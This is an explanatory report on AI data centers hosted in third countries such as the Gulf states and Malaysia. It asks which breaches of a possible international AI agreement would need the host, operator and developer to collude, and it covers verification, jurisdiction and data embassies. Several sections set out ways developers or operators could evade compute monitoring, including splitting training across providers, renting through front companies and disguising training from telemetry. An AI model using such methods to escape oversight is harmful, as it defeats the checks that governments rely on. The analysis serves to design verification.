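# Third-country hosting of AI data centers: whether a breach of an AI agreement needs the host, the operator and the developer to collude

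## What is third-country hosting, and who takes part in it?

Third-country hosting means running an AI developer's computing in a data center outside the developer's own country. A developer is a company that trains AI models or runs them for users, and a data center is a building that houses thousands of computers with their power supply and cooling. The best-known sites for American developers are in the Gulf, especially in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, while Chinese developers have rented computing power in Southeast Asia. These hosts are called third countries because they are neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers.

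Third-country hosting matters for agreements between governments to limit AI development. A developer that broke such an agreement at home would be under one government and often in its own buildings. Abroad, it would also depend on a second government and, in many cases, on a local company that runs the machines, and any of these parties could reveal the breach. Whether that makes cheating harder depends on who the parties are and how much each has to know.

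### Why developers compute abroad

Most accounts give electricity as the first reason for hosting AI data centers abroad. The clusters of chips that train the largest models draw gigawatts of power, and one gigawatt is roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces. In late 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, explained the first wave of Gulf deals using a forecast from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. The institute expected AI data centers worldwide to need another 130 gigawatts by 2030, while all American power generation would probably grow by 30. The gap is smaller than it looks because the first figure is global and the second is national. Even so, Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, doubted that the United States could build more than a few five-gigawatt data centers by 2030, even with government help.

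Delays add to the shortage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes grid connections that take years in some parts of the United States, slow environmental reviews and growing local opposition, with county moratoriums on new data centers in effect and statewide ones moving through legislatures. It also notes that the country is among the fastest in the world at getting power to new data centers, and that American companies are quicker than most to build their own generators on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Domestic constraints are therefore probably a weaker reason to build abroad than the 2024 arithmetic suggested, and the advantages host countries offer deserve at least as much weight.

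Part of that pull again comes from power and permits. Fist pointed to the Gulf states' record of building plants quickly under lighter rules. The rest comes from money, because several leading developers depend on private capital, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE have sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) looking for industries that will outlast oil. Those funds have bought into AI infrastructure, and some of that infrastructure has since gone to their home countries.

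Companies like to place the chips that answer users' queries, a task called inference, close to their customers, because distance adds delay. Training, the long computation that produces the model, can happen almost anywhere. A developer therefore has reason to serve Gulf or Asian customers from Gulf or Asian sites whatever the price of electricity, but has reason to train there only if power, speed or money makes those sites more attractive. The distinction is imperfect, since developers also run inference for their own research, and a site opened to serve customers could end up doing development work.

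Chinese developers have their own reason to use third-country hosting, which is that the United States controls exports of advanced AI chips. The best chip that Chinese buyers can get with a license is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A developer in Beijing can rent better chips in another country and use them remotely, so no chip enters China. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities rent computing power. Four days later, Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed," but it was too early to know whether the restrictions had worked.

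### The parties and what each contributes

Suppose a developer in California wants to use ten thousand AI chips in the Gulf. It may never own anything there, but it supplies the models and researchers, and its fees provide much of the revenue that makes the site worth building.

A landlord, also called a colocation provider, owns the building, including its power and cooling systems, and leases out space in it. One example is Equinix, an American company that opened its fourth UAE site in September 2024. The operator is the company that runs the computers in the building and sells or provides access to them. Its staff install and repair the chips and manage customers' login accounts.

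A chip supplier, most often Nvidia, provides the chips. Lenders such as banks, bond investors and funds put up the money for them long before customers pay, and expect repayment and regular financial reports in return. Other investors provide money in exchange for a share of the business. One of them, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX, joined a $100 billion alliance in 2024 to build data centers in the United States and abroad.

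At least two governments have some control over a third-country data center. The host government, in the country where the data center stands, grants the permits and often supplies land, power or capital. Its law applies inside the building, and Brookings points out that this may let it make companies disclose data or change how they operate. The host's bargaining position improves with time, because a developer that has come to rely on a site can move only at great expense. The home government, in the country where the developer has its headquarters, can apply its own law to the developer's managers and offices.

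The chip supplier's government can also be involved, in addition to the host's and the developer's. American companies designed and sold almost all AI chips in 2024, so the US government could hold up a site by withholding export licenses. In mid-September of that year, Microsoft was still waiting for licenses to ship some of the components for its deal with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. When an American developer computes in the Gulf, the US is both the developer's home government and the chip supplier's government, but when a Chinese developer rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, the host has to deal with two rival governments.

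Washington can also set conditions through export licenses. In 2024 the Commerce Department extended its Validated End User program to data centers, giving approved foreign sites easier access to American chips if they first met security standards. Transformer expected further conditions, including on-site reviews, reporting duties and security commitments from the host government. So some hosts were already negotiating over outside scrutiny of their data centers, even though no AI agreement was in prospect.

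### Who fills which role

These seven roles rarely mean seven independent parties, because one company often fills several of them.

In the simplest arrangement, a foreign cloud company runs its own site. In 2024, for example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) committed $5.3 billion to at least three data centers in Saudi Arabia. In such cases the landlord and operator are typically the same American company, which may also be the developer if it trains its own models, as Google and Microsoft do. The host government is the only major party from the host country, but it still carries some of the risk. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East. Iranian state media said Iran struck the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations.

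Elsewhere the operator is a local company with links to the state. G42, which has close ties to Abu Dhabi's ruling family, was building data centers in 2024 as part of a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion. It is also building Stargate UAE, a campus for the American developer OpenAI. Google announced a partnership with Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund in 2024. In these cases the host government and the operator are hard to tell apart, and the developer is a customer or partner of both.

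Some American analysts worried about such operators from the start. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project in Washington, warned that Gulf countries could keep the chips at home and still sell China access to them, or train models themselves and send the models to China. To address such concerns, G42 announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese suppliers and would not deal with any company on the US export control list.

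Another kind of operator is a small cloud firm that owns little besides its chips. It leases space from a landlord, fills it with machines, often bought on credit, and rents them to customers in other countries. The best-known example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the center of a 2026 controversy over AI chips. On paper, this arrangement has the most separate parties, since the landlord, operator and developer are different companies, possibly from different countries. But the operator may also be the weakest of them, since a young firm can depend on one or two large customers and have little power to question them.

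### What an agreement to limit AI development would contain

The terms of such an agreement have to come from proposals. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider rules that an outsider could check. Examples include a limit on the number of computing operations used to train a model and a duty to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, before their wide release.

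The verification body, meaning whatever organization checks compliance, then has two jobs. States would declare their large-scale AI computing, and the body would confirm that the declared models, data and code were the real ones and followed the rules. It would also confirm that the declarations were complete, with no undeclared work running on spare capacity in a known data center and no hidden data center or scattered stock of chips. Baker and colleagues restrict this to computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, so ordinary research would fall outside it.

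The paper describes six ways of checking compliance, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that record data such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the intelligence services of the states concerned. Engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technical tools when the paper appeared, but the methods that rely on people need far less preparation.

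Baker and colleagues write that the success of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Computing abroad could change both. It may add companies and a government to those who have to keep the secret, and there is no obvious reason for a foreign data center owner to be as loyal to a developer as the developer's own staff. But a host government can also refuse entry to inspectors or punish residents who speak to them. For refusals, Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice in nuclear inspections of treating a failure to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

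No binding international agreement that limits AI development was in force in early December 2026. The treaty that comes closest in legal form is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the OECD's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as the first legally binding international instrument in the field. Its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Twenty-nine countries signed another treaty in July 2026, as Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, reported, and that one sets up an intergovernmental organization. The United Nations has had a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss its governance since August 2025, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

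The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have not gone beyond talks. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that their September 2026 summit produced no major breakthroughs, though they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary that should be treated with care. Bessent's account was narrower and more specific: both sides accepted that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The two presidents were due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Even on weapons,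 governments still lack firm rules after years of talks. Negotiators in Geneva ended their November session by extending the talks for two years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Companies have moved a little faster, though without binding commitments. In September 2026, leading AI firms signed an accord to police themselves. The headline of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) called it "morally binding." OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) welcomed the proposal but doubted that it would hold, because voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

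No agreement of this kind has yet covered a foreign data center, so evidence about how the parties would behave has to come from export controls, hosting contracts, criminal investigations and past cases in which governments and companies kept secrets across borders.

### Collusion and defection

A breach is either conduct that the agreement would forbid, such as a training run above the ceiling, or a failure to declare something that it would require to be declared, such as a hall of chips. The questions for any breach in a hosted data center are which parties would have to collude for it to happen and stay hidden, and which of them might defect.

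Collusion means that two or more parties knowingly cooperate to commit or hide a breach. For example, a developer and an operator collude if they agree to book one forbidden training run under five customer names so that each booking looks small. Wilful blindness is a separate case, in which a party deliberately avoids finding out. An example is an operator that never asks what its only customer is doing, even though that customer runs a whole building of chips at full load for four months. This operator has not colluded with anyone and can report only suspicions, but its power bills and access logs could still be very useful to an inspector.

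Defection means giving information about a breach to the verification body or to another government. For example, a landlord defects if it sends inspectors its tenant's electricity readings because they do not match the tenant's declaration. Withdrawal means ending one's part in the arrangement without reporting the breach. An operator worried about the same tenant might cancel the contract, citing commercial reasons. The developer then loses the use of its chips for a while and looks for another host, but the inspectors learn nothing.

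## Which breaches would need the host, the operator and the developer to act together?

A company or government can hide or report a breach only if it knows about it, and each party to a third-country data center knows something different. Officials in the host country know that the building exists, the landlord knows how much power it draws, the operator knows which machines each customer rents, and only the developer knows what those machines are computing. All of them would have to collude only in a breach that each would otherwise notice. Of the five kinds of breach discussed here, an undeclared data center comes closest to needing all of them to collude. An undeclared training run is furthest from it, because the developer may need no help from anyone.

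### What each party can observe

Officials in the host country learn about a data center mostly from the records created when its builder gets land, permits and a grid connection and brings chips through customs. From these records they can work out how big the site is but not what the chips are for. The planning department, the grid company and the customs service may also each hold only some of the records, with nobody combining them.

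*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find data centers of more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024. Satellites can spot these sites by their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller sites, which also employ fewer people and leave fewer documents behind. A government with its own permit and electricity records should do better than a satellite, but its officials could plausibly be unaware of a small enough site.

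The landlord's staff know how much electricity each tenant uses, how much heat the cooling system removes and how many racks (the cabinets that hold the computers) stand in each hall, but they can't see what the computers are running. Power use shows fairly well how many chips are working, but it is a poor guide to whether they are training AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that climate simulations and financial models also draw a lot of power, and that as of April 2026 nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

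Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, have since estimated error rates, though from simulated power data. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' queries produces no such rhythm. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96 percent of the training runs that the operator did not try to hide, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a day of readings, it also detected most of the runs that a simulated operator did try to hide. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could also cause false alarms. A landlord that reads its meters once a month for billing can't see a cycle that lasts a second, so its present records are evidence of scale, and it would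 need a faster meter to get evidence of training.

The operator sees more of a developer's computing than any other outsider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud companies record, based on interviews with large and small providers and a review of their privacy policies. These companies already hold a customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, the type and number of chips it has rented, and the hours it used them. They also monitor power use and the traffic between machines, and some measure how hard each chip is working. A customer can fake parts of its identity, but it can hardly alter the record of chips and hours, because the operator creates that record.

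An operator can use these records to calculate an upper limit on how much computing a customer has done. It multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, by the share of that speed the chips reached, and by the seconds they ran. Heim and colleagues give an example based on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations (single multiplications or additions) for one training run. To reach it, a customer would need about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, assuming that the chips averaged 34 percent of their top speed. Few customers rent on that scale, so an operator would know which ones to look at. It wouldn't know whether a customer had used the computing to train one model, to train twenty smaller ones or to answer queries.

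The operator normally can't see the customer's code, data or model. Cloud companies promise not to look except in narrow circumstances, such as a legal order. Some rent out "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer installs all the software. The operator then loses most of its view of activity inside the machines, although it still runs the network that connects them and bills the customer.

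The developer knows the code, the data, the model and the purpose of a job, which the operator can't see, but it may know little about the building. A researcher in California can send a job to a cluster in the Gulf without knowing who owns the site, who rents the next hall or whether anyone has declared the site to a verification body.

Outsiders at the site may also lack the declaration itself. A false declaration can be recognized only by comparing it with the facts, but the verification body holds the declarations and the operator holds the facts about the hardware. Unless an agreement makes them share this information, an operator could see a breach and be unable to recognize it.

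### The proposal to make cloud companies intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that governments require cloud companies to use what they can see of their customers' activity to help enforce AI rules, much as banks already have to help stop money laundering. The companies would have four roles. As securers, they would protect their customers' models from theft. As record-keepers, they would keep usage data that investigators could consult after an incident. As verifiers, they would check who a customer is, whether it is training a model or only running one, and how much computing it uses. As enforcers, they would cut off customers that broke the rules. Most of the data would stay with the company, which would pass information on when the law required it or when it had grounds to suspect a violation.

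President Biden's executive order would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained very large models. The Commerce Department proposed rules for this in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a treaty under which large providers would have to verify their customers, log their usage and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified, and regulators would inspect the records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a narrower system in which cloud companies would report twice a year how much computing each customer had used, with bills and allocation logs as proof.

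If the scheme worked, a developer could no longer rely on the operator not knowing about a large breach. The operator would have a duty to check, so it would have to report the breach, neglect its duty or join in. The proposal is therefore an attempt to make collusion necessary where it isn't now. Critics, and Heim and colleagues themselves, give several reasons why it would often fall short.

An operator can check how much computing a customer uses far better than what the customer uses it for. Heim and colleagues rate record-keeping as highly feasible and the detection of large training runs as likely feasible. They think an operator can't at present confirm which model or data a customer used without reading the customer's files, and encryption prevents that. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, describes how the large American cloud companies sell "confidential computing", which processes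 data in an isolated part of the hardware that the company's own staff can't read. Lu also argues that forcing companies to break this protection might violate the US Constitution's limits on searches and compelled speech, and that it would be legally safer for the government to demand only usage figures, such as processing power and training time. That argument is specific to American law, but American operators abroad would probably offer their customers the same technical protection.

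An operator that can't look inside its customers' workloads has to infer what they are from indirect signs. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that recognized AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy, but warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer. They also doubt that results from tidy research data would carry over to a working data center. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier on nine basic readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. It identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. Such a tool would often give an operator good reason to ask questions, but rarely proof.

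Ansari notes that the records also don't add up one customer's use across several providers, and that they leave out any site a developer runs for itself. Governments in the EU, the United States and Britain that set rules or tests based on the amount of computing have relied on developers' self-reported figures.

All of this assumes that the operator wants to detect a breach. When the operator and developer are the same company or close partners, both gain from fast progress. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports in these cases, and recommend extra outside scrutiny and whistleblower schemes. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a customer trying to disguise a training run controls only its own software, whereas an operator controls everything that runs on the machines, so nobody could trust the operator's readings without tamper-resistant safeguards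 in the hardware.

A state that runs the computers itself is the hardest case. Another paper by Ansari, *Beyond Training* (2026), examines controls for models already in use. It calls oversight through intermediaries "necessary but insufficient" and finds none of twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that operates the system. A host government that owns the operator could be such a state.

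Heim and colleagues warn that if one country imposes these duties alone, cloud companies and their customers may move to places with laxer rules. A developer that already runs its computing in several countries would find it easy to move.

### Five breaches, party by party

Suppose a developer declares that it uses a Gulf data center to answer customers' queries, and then also trains a model there that is larger than the agreement allows. Only the developer has to act for this breach to happen. The host has nothing to conceal, because the site is on the verification body's list and the permit and customs files stay the same. The landlord sees a busy hall, as before. The operator may have data that would interest an inspector, such as steady heavy use of tens of thousands of chips for months. But a developer that rents whole machines for a long period has paid for that use, and an operator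 that has never seen the declaration has no reason to find it odd.

How much the operator could notice depends on the rule. A run above a size limit uses chips and hours that appear in the bills. Skipping a required safety test uses no extra computing, so the operator, the landlord and the host have nothing to notice, and only people who work for the developer could report it. Where the developer runs the site itself, there is no independent operator to become suspicious. Hosting abroad then involves a foreign government, but that government can't see what the machines are running.

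Keeping the run secret could still take more people than starting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check called compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier tests whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. Once inspectors ask for the logs, the operator has to hand over true ones, falsify them or refuse. A developer that started the run without help might therefore need the operator's help later to hide it, and would then have to tell the operator at least part of the secret.

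An agreement might also cap the total computing that one developer may use. The developer could exceed the cap by renting from several operators, or by renting through front companies that conceal the real buyer. This would require the developer to act, along with the people who run any front companies. Each operator could be unaware of the breach, because it would see only a customer renting a modest amount and would lack the figures to calculate the developer's total.

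Researchers disagree about how easily a developer could avoid detection by splitting training among cloud providers. Heim and colleagues reason that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. A threshold just above today's models would therefore force a developer to use more than ten providers, and few companies can supply that much computing. They also want operators to record how fast a customer could compute as well as how much it has used, so that very large rentals are noticed early. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are similarly hopeful, based on assumptions about cloud companies' abilities that they consider realistic. Rahman and Tajdari point out that detection depends on each company reliably recognizing training on its own machines.

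Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, is less hopeful. He modeled recent methods of training over slow connections and concluded that a well-funded developer could exceed proposed limits by using many sites, each too small to attract monitoring. More companies would then hold a piece of the evidence, but each would have less to tell an inspector, since it might host only a few racks of chips.

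The host matters most when the breach is an undeclared data center. By Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of chips to power, the 60,000 H100 chips in the earlier example would draw about 60 megawatts, six times the size at which satellites reliably find a site. Rahman also considers a data center of that class impossible to hide, because of its power use and physical size. The host's officials would have issued the permits, the grid company would have connected the site, and customs would have cleared tens of thousands of expensive chips. The operator knows where its machines are, and a developer that trains a forbidden model there knows about the run. All three would know something incriminating, or could find it out by asking.

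Even a breach that uses an undeclared site may not need all three to collude. A developer that rents capacity remotely may assume that the operator has declared the site. If the developer's own work is lawful, only the operator and the host are involved in the breach. If the site is small, the host may be unaware of the breach. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as agreements set lower limits on computing, because smaller sites can then exceed the limit.

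Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI, a research group, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large data centers that held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million chips to their owners, which leaves between hundreds of thousands and several million without a known owner. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret buildings.

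Selling computing to a customer that the rules exclude is also a breach, and it requires only a customer that knows it is excluded and an operator that sells carelessly. The operator may not know who the real buyer is if the customer rents through a subsidiary or a front company. Unless its own law makes operators disclose their end users, as Malaysia has moved to do, the host can observe little, because computing sold over the internet doesn't pass through customs. An American developer that rents most of the same building may not know of the sale either.

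In the last case the host or the operator uses the computers without the developer. For example, Gulf states might train their own models on imported chips, as Konstantin Pilz has warned, or an operator might copy a customer's model and run it in secret. The operator has to take part because its staff control the machines, but it may act for itself or because the government orders, pays or owns it. The developer may not know. It would probably notice if chips it had rented disappeared or slowed down, but it can't see the halls it doesn't rent. Confidential computing makes it harder for an operator to monitor the developer, but here it helps the developer by keeping the operator from reading the model.

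| Breach | Who must act | Who may have to look away | Who can remain ignorant | Must all three collude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training run in a declared data center | Developer | Operator, if it knows what the developer declared | Host, landlord and often the operator | No |
| Limit exceeded through several operators or front companies | Developer and anyone who runs a front company | Operators that don't check who owns their customers | Host, landlords and each single operator | No |
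| Undeclared data center | Operator, and the developer if it trains a forbidden model there | Host, whose offices approved the land, power and imports | Landlord; a developer doing lawful work; the host, if the site is small | Nearly, if the site is large and the run forbidden |
| Access sold to a barred customer | Barred customer, and the operator as seller | Operator, if it doesn't ask who is buying | Host, landlord and other developers at the site | No |
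| Host or operator uses the computers without the developer | Operator, alone or for the host | Host, if the operator acts alone | Developer and landlord | No, since the developer is left out |

The claim that cheating abroad takes three colluding parties is therefore too strong for four of the five breaches, and it holds for the undeclared site only above a certain size. It is more accurate as a claim about hiding a breach from inspectors. Every party in the "can remain ignorant" column still has files, and a developer can't control what an ignorant landlord or operator does with them when an inspector visits. How much protection hosting abroad adds therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors can get those files.

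### Not asking as a substitute for collusion

For a developer planning a breach, an operator that doesn't ask questions is in some ways better than an accomplice. An accomplice has to know about the breach, may want money to keep quiet and could later report it in exchange for leniency. The uninformed operator receives its normal fee and has nothing definite to confess, but the developer has less control because it can't ask that operator to falsify a log.

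The line between wilful blindness and ordinary ignorance depends on what a party could easily have found out. Landlords don't normally know what their tenants compute, but an operator that rents out a building full of chips to a newly founded company without asking who owns it is closer to wilful blindness. Customers with legitimate secrets also pay cloud companies not to look at what they compute, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company's ignorance is part of the service or a cover for a breach.

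Governments can respond by making it a violation not to ask, and American export controls already partly do this. Under a US rule published in January in the Federal Register (2026), applicants for certain licenses to export advanced chips must show that the recipient will screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. They must also list remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to examine their customers' corporate structure. A customer's own address may not settle whether a sale needs a license, because the location of its ultimate parent's headquarters also matters.

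Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could borrow the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients. A bank may commission an intelligence report on such a customer and on whoever ultimately controls it. A determined customer may still lie, but investigators can use the false answer in the operator's files, or the missing answer if the operator never asked.

Identity checks of this kind suit the barred customer and the front company. They do little about an undeclared run, where the customer may be a well-known developer with a valid contract and the operator already knows who it is. In that case the operator lacks the developer's declaration. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators collect statements from large customers about what they intend to run and compare them with actual usage. If an agreement required the developer to give its operator the same declaration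 it gave the verification body, the operator could no longer overlook a large discrepancy in good faith. It would have to report the discrepancy or become an accomplice, so the developer would need the operator's silence from the start.

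## Which government answers for a data center on foreign soil?

An inspector who wants an operator's logs needs a government that can order the operator to hand them over. Several governments may have that power over a data center in a third country, and they may disagree about whether anyone should see the logs. States that signed an AI agreement would also have to decide which of them is at fault when a company trains a forbidden model abroad.

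### Territory and nationality

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, companies and events. International law recognizes several grounds for it, and two matter most here. Territorial jurisdiction covers conduct that occurs in a state's territory or has substantial effects there. Nationality jurisdiction covers a state's own citizens and companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain both in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and note that governments rely on nationality less often.

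Suppose a Chinese developer rents machines in Malaysia from a company headquartered in Singapore. Malaysia has territorial jurisdiction over what happens in the data center, Singapore has nationality jurisdiction over the operator, and China has nationality jurisdiction over the developer, so all three can claim authority over the same training run. If the chips are American, the United States can also impose export rules, as it did in November 2026 when it restricted remote access.

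Often only two governments are involved. When an American developer uses an AWS site in Saudi Arabia, the operator and the developer both answer to the US government. When OpenAI uses G42's Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE is both the host and the operator's government. Counting companies can therefore overstate how many governments could expose a breach.

A state may make rules for its companies abroad, but its police and inspectors can't act in another country without that country's consent. Singapore could order the operator's directors to produce the logs and punish them if they refused, but it couldn't send officers into the Malaysian data center on its own authority. Nationality jurisdiction therefore works best for evidence the operator can send to headquarters, such as usage records, but someone has to visit the building to count the chips.

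Governments have already used this power to get data. Microsoft spent years resisting an American warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American cloud companies to produce data they control, wherever they store it. China also has laws that compel its companies to comply with such requests, according to Richardson and colleagues. The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations, so it would help enforce an AI agreement only if Congress made the breach a crime. Congress could instead pass a separate law requiring operators to report.

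### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues studied how often a foreign government could reach a data center through its operator. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases. They recorded 26 variables for each project and reviewed the entries by hand. Their list has 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with $360 billion of reported investment. It excludes the United States, where American jurisdiction is not in doubt.

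Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power. The table gives their estimates of who operates the projects, by number of projects and by investment, with separate columns for projects that reportedly involve AI.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
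| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese company, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for nearly half (48 percent) of the investment, because their projects are more expensive. Richardson and colleagues combine this with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives 76 percent of world capacity that Washington could reach, either because it is on American soil or because an American company runs it. The calculation is rough because the 54 percent comes from a count of very large "hyperscale" data centers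 and the 48 percent from investment announcements, which measure different things.

The data have other weaknesses, which bias the estimate in different directions. Some governments underreport their computing projects, and information on China is especially scarce, so the Chinese share is probably too low. The American share could also be too low, since some unidentified operators may be American. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75 percent of the investment. The search for "sovereign" projects may also have favored state-backed sites over the commercial data centers where a small cloud firm might put its chips. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024, before OpenAI and G42 announced their Abu Dhabi campus.

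The study also defines "operator" broadly, to include any company that runs a site or provides cloud services there. Its starting list of American operators includes Equinix, which would count as a landlord here. Washington could therefore get a tenant's power readings from Equinix, but perhaps no record of what the tenant's customers had rented.

### Who could make an operator speak

The value of American jurisdiction over so many sites depends on which country's developer has broken the rules. If a French or Saudi developer trained a forbidden model in a data center run by Microsoft, the US government could demand the usage records without the help of the developer's government. Microsoft would be a good source of evidence because it answers to a state with no stake in protecting the developer.

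The case is harder if the developer is also American. If the US government wanted to enforce the agreement, it could question both companies at home and would hardly need the host. But if it tolerated the breach, the host would be the only other state with the authority to compel the companies to produce evidence. American dominance among operators makes the United States a strong enforcer against other countries' developers but leaves fewer independent checks on American ones.

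Chinese developers abroad would more often depend on foreign operators. Chinese operators outside China account for only 1 percent of the investment in the study, and the true share would have to be many times higher to change this conclusion. Beijing has no nationality jurisdiction over a Malaysian or Singaporean operator, so it could not legally order that company to keep quiet. It could still offer money or threaten to withdraw business.

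Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. Elsewhere, at most one of the two governments could learn about the country's data centers by questioning its own operators. In several countries with large investments, including India, South Korea and South Africa, they identified more than $10 billion of projects with neither an American nor a Chinese operator.

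The projects without an identified operator are the biggest problem for a verification body, because it can't ask a government to question a company it can't name. Some were still being planned and may not have chosen an operator yet. For the others, the host is best placed to identify the operator, because it can make the building's owner name its tenants. An agreement could require every host to keep a list of operators and their home countries, which would take little work compared with inspecting the machines.

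Even a known operator may be caught between two governments, because its own may demand records that the host's law forbids it to export. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States to have to negotiate such claims with host countries, as it did over the CLOUD Act. The operator might obey whichever government could hurt it more, and that could well be the host if the company has billions of dollars of equipment there.

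### Data embassies

Some hosts have offered to give up part of their jurisdiction by allowing data embassies. A data embassy is a data center, or a separate part of one, where the host lets a foreign state's law govern the data. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg, after cyberattacks in 2007 knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites. It wanted copies of its official registers abroad so that the state could keep working after an attack or an invasion.

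Luxembourg's parliament printed the agreement in a bill to approve it (Chambre des Députés, 2017). No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, although Luxembourg may presume that approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg's courts can't seize the equipment or the data, and Estonia may encrypt its communications. The building is not legally an embassy, and the agreement gives no immunity to individuals. Luxembourg's police could therefore question a technician who worked there, as long as they did so outside the premises.

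Bahrain put a similar idea into general legislation with *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018). The decree applies to foreign customers of designated cloud providers if the customer's country is on a list that Bahrain's cabinet draws up. Courts and authorities in that country have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content, which includes software, data and the results of computations. A trained model would presumably count as content. The operator's records of how many chips the customer rented and for how long do not obviously count, so Bahrain can probably still demand them.

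A provider in Bahrain that receives an order from a foreign court must tell the country's attorney general and supply a copy. So if American authorities ordered a provider to disclose an American developer's files, the Bahraini government would learn of the investigation. The rule might alert an official who was helping to hide a breach, but it would also make it harder for a host to claim ignorance later.

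Saudi Arabia has proposed the most ambitious version. CST (2025), the Saudi communications regulator, opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and closed it a month later. The draft contains three kinds of hub, meaning a data center or a clearly separated part of one:

- In a private hub, a foreign government runs the site for its own use under a treaty with Saudi Arabia. Its staff, premises and data would have immunities, and according to O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, the Saudi authorities could enter only to deal with emergencies such as fires.
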